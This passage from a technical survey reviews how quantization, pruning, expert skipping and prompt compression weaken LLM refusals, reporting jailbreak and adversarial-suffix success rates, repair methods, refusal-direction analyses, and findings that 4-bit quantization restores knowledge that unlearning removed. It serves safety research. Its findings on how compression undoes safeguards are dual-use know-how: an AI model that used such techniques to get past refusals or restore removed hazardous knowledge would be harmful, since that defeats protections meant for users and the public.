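Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used harmful requests directly, to solve a different problem. Developers often train a chat model further on their own data, a step called fine-tuning, and this can weaken its refusals. Tan and colleagues tried to restore them during quantization. For each layer of the original chat model, they fitted a simple linear classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests by their activations. They then adjusted the quantizer's scaling and clipping, which determine how it maps weights and activations to the values it can store, using a different loss for each kind of request:

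$$L = \begin{cases} \lVert Wh - \widehat{W}\hat{h} \rVert^2 & \text{for harmless requests,} \\ \lambda \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(v \cdot \hat{h} + b)}\big) & \text{for harmful requests.} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat{h}$ is its quantized version, and $v$ and $b$ define the classifier. The first line keeps the layer's output on harmless requests close to its original value. The second penalises the quantized model when the classifier fails to recognise a harmful request. The penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 3.05 when the classifier's output $v \cdot \hat{h} + b$ is −3, and 0.05 when it is 3. The method needs examples of harmful and harmless requests, but no safe replies.

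After fine-tuning on data that was 5% harmful, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 40.4 on AdvBench, where lower is safer. Quantizing it to 8 bits with the new loss reduced the score to 7.9, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%. The process took 1.4 hours on an A6000 GPU, or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, and used 7 gigabytes of GPU memory.

This shows that changing the loss can greatly change how safely a quantized model behaves. It doesn't show that the loss prevents damage from quantization, because the damage here came from fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues mainly compare their 8-bit models with uncompressed models that use other defences, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from that of ordinary 8-bit quantization.

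### Repairing a model after compression

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for putting back a few of the weights that pruning has removed from models that take images as well as text. The method starts with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. It almost switches off each head in turn and measures how much the model's response to harmful requests changes. Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so this takes 784 comparisons.

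Within the heads that matter most, the method scores every weight twice, using the same formula as the pruning method. One score comes from harmful images and instructions paired with refusals, and the other from harmless examples. Li, Yi and colleagues typically used 128 examples of each. The method restores the weights in the set

$$\big(S_{\text{safety}}(q) \cap S_{\text{utility}}(p_{\max})\big) \setminus S_{\text{utility}}(p),$$

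where $S(q)$ means the top $q$ percent by that score. For instance, if pruning kept the top 50% by general usefulness, the method might restore a removed weight that ranks in the top 35% for safety and the top 70% for usefulness.

They pruned six models to 50% sparsity with Wanda and measured the average attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests with images, neither of which they had used for scoring.

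| Model | Original (%) | Pruned (%) | After restoring weights (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 27 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8 | 22.2 | 16.8 | 35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 104 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 17 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 15 |

The method restored at most about 0.02% of the pruned weights, so the builds are almost the same size. But in five of the six models, it recovered less than half of the lost safety. The exception, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, had lost only 2.9 points.

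At least for Qwen2.5-VL, switching to a different label-free pruning method lowered the attack success rate more than the repair did. When Li, Yi and colleagues pruned the model to the same sparsity with SparseGPT, its attack success rate was 3.1% without any repair, compared with 11.0% for the repaired Wanda build. Its general performance was only slightly lower, at 87.3 against 88.6.

It is also unclear whether the restored weights matter specifically to safety. At 60% sparsity, restoring them raised Qwen2-VL's general performance from 48.2 to 63.4, while its attack success rate fell only from 27.1% to 25.6%. A useful control would restore the same number of weights from the same heads, selected by the usefulness score alone.

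The results were similar in two text-only models. On 100 AdvBench requests, the method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful replies from 6 to 4 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 23 to 19, recovering 33% and 21% of the lost safety, respectively. The safety scores came from the other 420 AdvBench requests, so the test closely resembled the calibration data.

*Q-resafe* trains the compressed model instead. It gives the same prompts to the original model and the quantized copy, then treats the original's reply $y_w$ as the better one and the copy's reply $y_l$ as the worse one. This requires no human labels. It trains the copy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of learning from such pairs:

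$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the copy before repair, $\pi$ is the copy during training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely relative to the copy's. The method updates only the weights with the highest SNIP scores, recalculates those scores from time to time, and stores the corrections at the same low precision as the copy.

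The next table gives the results for a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B, repaired using prompts from ordinary conversations. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's answers from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate (%) | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
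| None | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |

The jump to 42.2% occurred when no weights were updated, so it shows the effect of skipping the repair, although *Q-resafe* presents it as evidence that identifying the critical weights is essential. Updating every weight gave the safest model and the best answers, so the evidence here favours retraining all the weights over selecting some. The benefit of selection is speed, since updating 60% of the weights was almost as effective and took 1.2 hours instead of 2.1.

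Much of the damage that *Q-resafe* repaired may not have come from rounding, either. The 42.2% attack success rate matches the paper's result for QLoRA, which quantizes a model and then fine-tunes it. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are about one-sixteenth as large as at 4 bits, the rate was still 41.7%. Fine-tuning probably caused most of the safety loss, as it did in *Q-realign*.

*Q-resafe* also has a version without training, which keeps the critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest. Under one setting chosen to weaken refusals, the original Llama-2-7B complied with 25.1% of harmful requests, the 4-bit AWQ build with 42.4% and the protected build with 25.0%. The protected build showed no increase over the original, but it averaged 11.2 bits per weight if the method protected its default share of 60%. An 8-bit AWQ build, which would be smaller, complied with 39.1%. That would favour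 protection if the figure were reliable, but rounding errors at 8 bits should do much less harm than those at 4 bits, so some other difference between the models may explain part of the result.

### Missing comparisons

The most important measurement missing from the main results for these six methods is a separate rate of over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. The results for every method except Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning include tests of general ability. MT-Bench and similar tests would reveal a model that refused ordinary questions, but probably not one that refused to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Kaya's 4-bit Llama resisted more jailbreaks partly because it had become more likely to refuse prompts written in a certain style, and a method that rewards refusal could easily have the same effect.

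Another missing comparison is with the simplest form of safety-aware selection, which is to add harmful requests and refusals to the calibration data without changing the compression method. Including code in the calibration text greatly affected how much coding ability survived in Xu and colleagues' pruning experiments, and including refusals might help preserve refusal behavior in the same way. If it does, a new score or loss would have to improve on that result to be worth using. Adding refusals would probably help AWQ less, because its results depend less on the calibration text.

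Differences between single builds may also be partly due to chance. In Kaya's experiments, random errors as large as rounding errors changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by as much as 7 points, which is more than several of the gains described here. A convincing test would compare several builds from each method, made with different calibration samples, and include controls that protect or restore the same number of randomly chosen weights.

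These experiments also don't show whether the methods would help with GGUF files, which people download most often. They cover only AWQ, GPTQ and several research methods. A publisher who now makes a GGUF file with one command would need examples of harmful requests, a copy of the base model or an hour or two of GPU time, depending on the method. The original model's developer is more likely to have all of these, and could publish a tested low-bit copy alongside the full one.

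## What changes inside a compressed model

The three views differ partly on whether compression erases the structure behind refusals, distorts it, or leaves it in place but weakens its effect on the reply. Most of the evidence comes from looking for the refusal direction again after compression.

### The refusal direction before and after

Chhabra and Khalili pruned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to 50% sparsity with Wanda or by magnitude, and quantized them with AWQ or LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method. They then repeated Arditi and colleagues' search for a refusal direction on each compressed copy, using that copy's own activations.

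At the compression levels tested, every compressed model reported still had a direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The results exclude magnitude-pruned Llama-3-8B, which had lost too much general ability.

Pruning seemed to move the best refusal direction. In the original Llama-2-7B, this direction came from layer 14, at the last token before the reply. After magnitude pruning, it came from layer 12, four tokens earlier. It moved in four of the five pruned versions and in none of the four quantized ones. Chhabra and Khalili also measured the cosine similarity between each version's direction and the original's, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was at least 0.99 for the quantized versions and between 0.34 and 0.90 for the pruned ones. They conclude that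 this difference is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

The low cosines probably exaggerate the change, because they compare directions from different layers or tokens, which would differ somewhat even in the uncompressed model. The only pruned build whose best direction stayed at the same layer and token has the highest cosine, 0.90. The search also keeps only the best direction, so a slight disturbance can change which of two nearly tied candidates it picks. Comparing directions at a fixed layer and token would avoid both problems. Even 0.34 is far from chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

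The attack success rates fit the explanation poorly. Chhabra and Khalili ran the pruning method Wanda with either ordinary instructions or harmful requests paired with refusals as calibration data. An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker adds to the end of a request to get past refusals.

| Build | Cosine with original direction | Attack success, plain requests (%) | Attack success, adversarial suffix (%) |
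|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | – | 16 | 9 |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | – | 1 | 1 |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |

In both models, calibrating Wanda on refusals instead of ordinary instructions moved the direction further but produced a safer build. Two Llama-2-7B builds with nearly the same cosine, 0.34 and 0.35, complied with 60% and 17% of plain requests. Chhabra and Khalili didn't measure attack success for the quantized builds, and relied on earlier work to claim that those builds are safer.

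The same table supports the third view. Replacing the general calibration text with refusals, with no other change, cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 24% to 13% in Llama-2-7B and from 13% to 4% in Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy on five general tests was 1.7 points lower in the first model and 0.3 points lower in the second. This is close to the simple comparison that the safety-aware methods lack, which would add refusals to the general text instead of replacing it.

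### What the repair restores

Chhabra and Khalili's repair strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model. If $W$ is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream and $r$ is the original model's refusal direction, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\,r^{\top} W .$$

The term $r\,r^{\top}W$ isolates the part of the layer's output that lies along $r$, so the edit multiplies that part by $1 + \alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$ and leaves the rest unchanged. This is Arditi and colleagues' permanent edit with the sign reversed, applied to only one layer. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the matrix. The edit needs no training, but it gives nonzero values to some of the weights that pruning set to zero in that layer.

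In magnitude-pruned Llama-2-7B, the repair lowered attack success on plain requests from 60% to about 48%, still far above the original model's 16%. It worked better on the version pruned with Wanda and calibrated on ordinary instructions, where the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 24% to about 14%, compared with 9% for the original. In the version calibrated on refusals, attack success on plain requests fell from 17% to about 10%, below the original's 16%.

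That last result suggests that the edit makes a model more likely to refuse, whether or not pruning had made it less likely to. Accuracy on the five general tests changed by at most two points, but none of those tests measures refusal of harmless requests. Applying the same edit to the uncompressed model would have shown how much of the improvement comes from repairing the effects of pruning and how much comes from extra refusal.

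### Directions that survive while behaviour changes

Some quantized models refuse far less than their originals even though their refusal direction is almost intact, so losing that direction does not explain the drop in refusals.

Kadadekar looked inside six uncompressed models and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, seven of which were hidden-danger cases. In every quantized build, the refusal direction stayed within about 14 degrees of the original (a cosine above 0.97), and the size of the shift did not distinguish the hidden-danger builds from the others. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token, or in how well its confidence matched its accuracy, did not distinguish them either.

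A fourth probe did find more rounding error in "safety-associated" neurons, which Kadadekar defined as those in the top 5% of their layer by the difference between their activations on harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, a gap much too large to put down to chance. But the gap appeared across the builds generally, so it didn't predict which of them would fail. It may also be unrelated to safety, because neurons that respond strongly to anything may have larger weights, and larger weights mean larger rounding steps. A fair control would be neurons that respond just as strongly but whose activations don't differ between harmful and harmless prompts.

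These null results are weaker than they look. Only two of the 11 builds were healthy, which leaves little to compare the failures with. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors it compares. If rounding halved the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations without changing the direction between them, the cosine similarity with the original direction would still be 1, even though the signal would be much weaker. Kadadekar suggests measuring the length in future work.

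Kaya measured how far each model's activation lies along the original refusal direction just before the model writes its next token. If this projection controls refusal, a lower value should go with more compliance. The table compares each build with its original. The mirror build reverses the sign of the rounding error, and MXFP4 is a different 4-bit format.

| Test | Build | Change in projection | Change in harmful compliance (points) |
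|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Twice the error | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Mirror | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, free start | 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Mirror | −0.13 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Twice the error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
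| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

The main 4-bit builds and their mirrors fit the prediction, but much of the rest doesn't. MXFP4 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by three-quarters as much as the default build did, without making the model more compliant. One build with random noise had much the same effect. With a free start, the default 4-bit build lowered the projection further, and compliance still didn't rise. Llama-3.2-3B with twice the rounding error had the largest change in behaviour of any build in the table, but its projection moved opposite to the prediction.

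Across all the builds Kaya tested, projection and compliance correlated at −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, which is not significant, and at −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B with a free start, which is barely significant. The projection seems to carry some information about refusal, but not enough to approve or reject a build. One likely reason is that the average projection can fall without changing many replies if few requests are close to a tie between refusing and complying. Refusal also involves more than one direction, and a single projection does not measure changes along the others.

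Xu and colleagues rounded the KV cache, a model's temporary record of earlier tokens, to 3 bits and measured the resulting error along the refusal direction. This error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusals collapsed, as in Mistral-7B. Qwen's total error was also more than four times as large, so its error along the refusal direction was only about twice as large relative to the total. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is consistent with error along this direction predicting behaviour only when it is large.

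### Features and circuits in vision-language models

A refusal direction is one direction among thousands. Elluru and colleagues used a tool called a crosscoder to compare many more at once in models that answer questions about images.

A crosscoder builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a feature, and ideally it stands for something recognisable, such as the colour red. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, here the original and its compressed copy. Every feature gets a direction $d_u$ in the uncompressed model and a direction $d_c$ in the compressed one. Two numbers then describe what happened to it:

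$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d_c\rVert}{\lVert d_u\rVert + \lVert d_c\rVert}, \qquad \theta = \cos(d_u, d_c).$$

If $\rho$ is near 0, the feature exists only in the original, and if it is near 1, only in the copy. If $\rho$ is in between, the two models share the feature, and $\theta$ measures how far it has rotated. Elluru and colleagues call a shared feature aligned if $\theta$ is at least 0.8 and redirected if it is below 0.5. A redirected feature that is also shorter in the copy counts as attenuated.

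They also ranked the models' components by importance. To do this, they ran a model on an altered image, such as one with the object in a different colour, and replaced one component's activations with those from the original image. The more this restored the original answer, the higher they ranked the component. The overlap columns in the next table compare these rankings before and after compression, giving the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either.

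| Model and method | Features shared (%) | Mean cosine of shared features | Overlap, 25 most important components | Overlap, 25 least important components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA, Wanda 50% | 98 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| BLIP-VQA, 4-bit | 64 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wanda 50% | 92 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 4-bit | 76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps a model's circuits (the components that work together on a task) but rotates and weakens its features. Quantization changes more of the circuits but leaves the surviving features better aligned with the originals.

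The claim about features agrees with Chhabra and Khalili's cosine similarities, but the claim about circuits is less well supported. Quantization preserved the set of most important components slightly better than pruning did, though it changed their order more. The large difference between the two methods is among the least important components, where a small disturbance could easily change the ranking without affecting what the model does.

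The dictionaries are also large relative to the data. Elluru and colleagues trained dictionaries of at least 3,072 features on about 470 examples, which were 70% of their 672 image questions. Depending on the settings, between 24% and 86% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated. The cut-off for counting a feature as shared also differed between methods.

Pruning was also the more severe kind of compression. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 47.9% to 42.0%, while quantization lowered it only to 45.6%. A rough calculation suggests this is because pruning changes the weights more. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve, zeroing the half closest to zero produces an error about 27% as large as the weight matrix, measured by the square root of the summed squares. Rounding to 4 bits in blocks of 32 produces an error of about 9%. Features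 may therefore rotate more under pruning only because 50% pruning is the bigger disturbance. Comparing pruned and quantized models at equal accuracy would settle this, and Chhabra and Khalili's models should be compared in the same way.

### Refusals in a vision-language model

To test refusals, Elluru and colleagues switched to a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, and a different 4-bit format, NF4. They wrote 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs and used a language model to sort the replies into genuine refusals, incoherent failures and compliance.

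The original model refused only 39.0% of the harmful inputs and complied with 61.0%. The 4-bit copy refused 33.9% and complied with 64.2%. Pruning 30% of the weights had a slightly larger effect, with the model refusing 31.7% and complying with 64.4%. At 50% pruning, genuine refusals fell to 22.0% and compliance fell to 56.1%, because another 22.0% of the replies were incoherent. Heavy pruning thus mostly replaced refusals with incoherent text. Elluru and colleagues note that compressed models often produce incoherent text that looks like a refusal, so a phrase-matching test could have missed part of the loss.

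These results can't be linked to the rotated features. The crosscoder compared features from the vision part of smaller models, using questions about colour and size, and nobody has shown that refusal depends on those features.

Elluru and colleagues also looked for the components behind refusal. They ran the model on a harmful input, replaced one component's activations with those from the matching harmless input, and measured how much this shifted the balance between words like "Sorry" and words like "Sure". The projector, which passes image information to the language model, had the largest effect, followed by attention blocks in layers 13 to 16. They then pruned only the 30 components with the largest effects, to 50% sparsity.

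The model gave genuine refusals to 32.5% of harmful inputs with the 30 "critical" components pruned, and to 32.6% on average with random sets of 30 pruned. This suggests that refusal did not depend specially on the "critical" components. With only the projector pruned, the top-ranked component, the rate was 35.8%.

So a component can strongly influence refusal when researchers swap its activations, yet still work after losing half its weights. The test is coarse, though. There are only 81 scored components, so a random set of 30 would include about 11 of the critical ones. Each component also holds millions of weights, and refusal could still depend on a small number of them that Wanda happened to keep.

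### How rounding can undo a small edit

Quantization can also weaken a safeguard that consists of very small changes to the weights, even without damaging any particular structure. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which is further training to stop a model from reproducing material such as private data, copyrighted books or hazardous knowledge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that 4-bit quantization restores much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Across the unlearning methods designed to also preserve general ability, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ were no better than round-to-nearest at preventing the knowledge from returning.

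In one experiment, a model trained on the Harry Potter novels scored 99.8 for reproducing their text. Unlearning the novels reduced this to 13.0 (23.8 in another of the paper's tables), but quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. Quantization didn't raise the score of a control model that had never trained on the novels (14.3 before, 13.6 after), so the knowledge must have survived in the unlearned model. The unlearned model's score on related facts it was supposed to keep also rose after quantization, from 33.7 to 51.3, so someone who checked only those facts would have seen an improvement.

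Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the edits. Unlearning methods change the weights very little, to avoid harming the model's other abilities, and many edited weights then round to the same values as before. Suppose the step is 0.01 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0337 to 0.0347. Both round to 0.03, and the edit is gone. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0345 to 0.0355, the rounded value changes from 0.03 to 0.04. When the weights lie evenly between the rounding boundaries, the chance that an edit of size $\delta$ leaves the rounded value unchanged is

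$$1 - \frac{|\delta|}{\Delta} \quad \text{for } |\delta| < \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the step. With an edit of 0.001 and a step of 0.01, about 90% of the weights round to the same value as before. At 8 bits the step is about one-sixteenth as large, or 0.0006, so an edit of 0.001 always changes the rounded value.

That can't be the whole explanation. The 10% of weights that do change jump by 0.01, ten times the intended edit, so the average change across all the weights is still 0.001. Rounding preserves the edit on average but makes it much noisier, and also gives every weight its own error of typically about 0.003. The unlearned model may therefore lose its edit partly because any disturbance of this size would upset such a delicate adjustment.

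*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) tries to remove this fragility by looking for weight values where small changes leave the unlearning equally effective, so that rounding errors do little harm. Changing about 0.1% of the weights was enough for a substantial gain.

In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) measured the size of the edits that unlearning makes in a model with about one billion weights. With two standard methods, only 0.7% and 0.9% of the edited weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step. They treat smaller edits as lost in quantization, but a smaller edit can still change the rounded value if the weight is near a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.01, for example, moving a weight from 0.0345 to 0.0355 is only a tenth of a step, but it changes the rounded value from 0.03 to 0.04.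 By their figures, the typical edit was 15% to 18% of a step, so a similar share of the weights probably changed value after quantization. Concentrating the edits in a few layers raised the share that moved at least half a step to 5.6%, and the forgetting survived quantization better.

Larger edits can damage a model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on a small part of the model, and in one case the text of the novels no longer returned at 4 bits, but the model's score on a trivia test fell from 6.7 to 0. However, *KUDA* (2026), which changes how a model represents the unwanted material, reports that the forgetting largely survives at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4.

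The evidence suggests that rounding usually doesn't undo safety training, even though safety training, like unlearning, edits an existing model. If refusals depended on edits as fragile as those made in unlearning, 4-bit copies would routinely answer harmful requests again, but most of the copies in Prasad and Pal's experiment were at least as resistant as their originals. Rounding could be much more likely to undo a small correction that a developer adds late, with a low learning rate, to fix one newly found problem. None of these unlearning experiments tests that case.

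### A parallel from compressed prompts

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed the prompt without changing the chat model's weights. A separate encoder turns a request into a short series of vectors, which the chat model receives instead of the words. Developers train such encoders to preserve the content of a text, usually by checking whether a model can reconstruct it. As with pruning and quantization, the objective doesn't include preserving refusals.

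On AdvBench, Mistral-7B refused 62.7% of the harmful requests in ordinary form and 20.4% in compressed form. The refusal rate for Llama-3.1-8B, with a different encoder, fell from 93.5% to 70.2%, and for Llama-2-7B only from 99.6% to 91.0%. The chat models themselves hadn't changed, so whatever they use to refuse was still there, but the compressed requests triggered it less often.

Nguyen and Lin restored many of the refusals by editing the compressed vectors. They compressed each prompt twice, once as written and once with a note saying that it violated the model's safety guidelines, and averaged the difference between the resulting vectors. Adding this average difference to vectors that a classifier flagged as unsafe raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on AdvBench to as high as 81.2%, well above where it started. Because the classifier restricted the edit to those vectors, refusals of harmless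 prompts stayed near zero. The edit in effect attaches a warning to suspicious requests, so the result shows that the model can still refuse, but not that the original signal has returned.

In a deliberately extreme experiment, Nguyen and Lin compressed the user's whole request, whereas such systems normally compress a long document and leave the question as text. Their measurements again show that a refusal direction tracks behaviour only loosely. For harmful requests that the models had refused when uncompressed, compression moved the average projection onto the refusal direction from clearly positive to negative in both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, yet Llama-2-7B still refused 85.9% of the harmful requests in the same set of prompts.

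## Whether importance scores find the weights that safety depends on

Pruning by a label-free score removes a safeguard by accident only if some of the weights behind refusal matter little on ordinary text and rank low enough on that text for the pruner to cut them. People who argue that compression removes safeguards unnoticed often cite evidence for the first condition but assume the second. People who favour safety-aware selection assume that scores computed on harmful requests and refusals identify the right weights to keep.

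### Weights that matter to refusal and little else

The best-known evidence for the first condition comes from Wei and colleagues. They scored the weights of two Llama-2 chat models twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with answers. About 3% of the weights ranked high on the safety data but not among the most important on the ordinary data. When these weights were removed, the smaller model complied with over 90% of harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

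A label-free pruner would not necessarily remove these weights. The weights counted as most important on ordinary data were only those in roughly the top few percent, whereas a pruner working at 50% sparsity keeps the whole top half. It would remove a little over half of the 3% if they are spread evenly through the lower ranks, and none if they cluster just below the top few percent.

Chhabra and Khalili's results suggest that pruning with ordinary importance scores keeps enough of the safety-critical weights for a model to refuse plain harmful requests. When they pruned Llama-2-7B with Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions, it complied with hardly more of these requests than the original did. If Wanda had removed most of the safety-critical weights that Wei and colleagues found, compliance should have been far higher. The pruned model was weaker against adversarial suffixes, so ordinary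 scores do miss something, but in this model the loss appeared mainly under attack.

Wei and colleagues also found that the weights with the highest safety scores matter to almost everything the model does. Without them, the model stopped refusing requests, but its general accuracy also fell to about 35%. This makes sense, because refusing a request requires understanding it and writing a grammatical reply. A label-free score already ranks such generally important weights highly. The top safety weights and the top ordinary weights overlapped less in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process one token at a time, than in the attention parts. Weights that matter mainly to safety are therefore more likely to be in the feed-forward parts.

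### Bias after pruning by different scores

A stronger criticism is that better importance scores do more harm. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) argue in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* that Wanda preserves a model's language so well that it hides the damage to its fairness. They pruned three chat models using three methods (Wanda, magnitude and random pruning) and asked each model the ambiguous questions from their quantization study, for which the right answer is always "unknown". They calibrated Wanda on 128 samples of C4.

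The table shows their results at 50% sparsity. The share of stereotyped answers is an average over five kinds of question, such as those about age or religion. A model that guessed among the three options would score about 33%.

| Model | Stereotyped, original (%) | Stereotyped, Wanda (%) | Stereotyped, magnitude (%) | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
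| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 8.94 | 13.10 | 54.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 51.9 | 41.1 | 4.37 | 4.52 | 6.29 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9 | 14.4 | 33.6 | 4.44 | 5.66 | 37.45 |

The argument rests on Mistral-7B. Wanda raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, which most checks would let through, while its stereotyped answers nearly doubled. At 51.9% the pruned model was well above chance, so it was favouring stereotypes and not just guessing. But Wanda left the other two models about as biased as before, and on Phi-3.5-mini magnitude pruning was far worse. (That build's perplexity had risen more than eightfold and its answers were close to guesswork.)

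Random pruning isn't a useful comparison. At 50% sparsity it raised perplexity to at least 97,000 in every model, so those models were unbiased only because they answered at random.

At 70% sparsity, Wanda did increase bias in all three models. They gave at least one stereotyped answer to between 48% and 59% of the questions they had never answered that way before. Perplexity also rose by 63% in Mistral-7B and by over 300% in the other two, so this damage would be hard to miss.

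Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights most active on ordinary text and discards those that help a model withhold judgement. That may have happened in Mistral-7B, but they didn't examine which weights Wanda removed or repeat the pruning with ambiguous questions in the calibration data. Another possibility is that Mistral-7B was already less inclined to withhold judgement. Before pruning, it answered "unknown" 60.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% for Phi-3.5-mini and 92.9% for Gemma-2-9B. If more of its answers were only slightly more probable than the alternatives, any change to the weights would have altered more of them.

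### Dropping experts by router weight

Mixture-of-experts models allow a more direct test on refusals, because the router already scores every expert for each token. An operator who wants faster replies can run fewer experts per token than the model was trained to use, skipping the lowest-ranked ones. The router's weight then serves as an importance score that needs no labels. Skipping experts speeds the model up without making it smaller, but it carries the same risk of leaving out something that refusal needs.

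*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) kept between two thirds and three quarters of the usual experts in seven models. It gave each model 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The middle column of the table shows whether the router rescales the weights of its chosen experts to add up to a fixed total.

| Model | Router rescales weights | Compliance, all experts (%) | Change with fewer experts (points) |
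|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | no | 46.6 | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | no | 24.2 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 43.6 | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | yes | 41.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | yes | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 10.0 | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | yes | 86.9 | −5.3 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, fell by less than two points, so a knowledge test wouldn't have revealed that three models refused less often. This supports the first view's modest claim. The loss depended on the jailbreak, though, since Qwen1.5-MoE complied with plain requests no more often than before. Human annotators put the rise in its compliance under the jailbreak at 13.6 points, counting only clearly harmful replies.

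The middle column suggests that leaving out experts affects refusal by reducing the experts' combined contribution to the layer's output, rather than, as one might first assume, by removing low-ranked experts that refusal depends on. Suppose a router gives four experts weights of 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, which add up to 0.45. Leaving out the last reduces the total to 0.37, so the experts' combined contribution falls by about 18%. A router that rescales would raise the other three weights to make up the difference.

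Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Lowering the total weight without removing any experts raised compliance in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compliance therefore rose because the remaining experts contributed too little, not because particular experts were missing. Rescaling the weights, which requires no information about safety, might have prevented much of the increase.

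Most of the change also arose while the model was reading the prompt and producing its first few tokens. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that, compliance stayed within 1.3 points of the original in all three models. The low-ranked experts were therefore needed mainly for the prompt and the start of the reply. Wanda and similar scores count every token equally, so they would underrate a weight that matters only then. Running all the experts early worked less well against jailbreaks that dictate the opening words of the reply or put the harmful task later in it.

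### Rare classes and rare features

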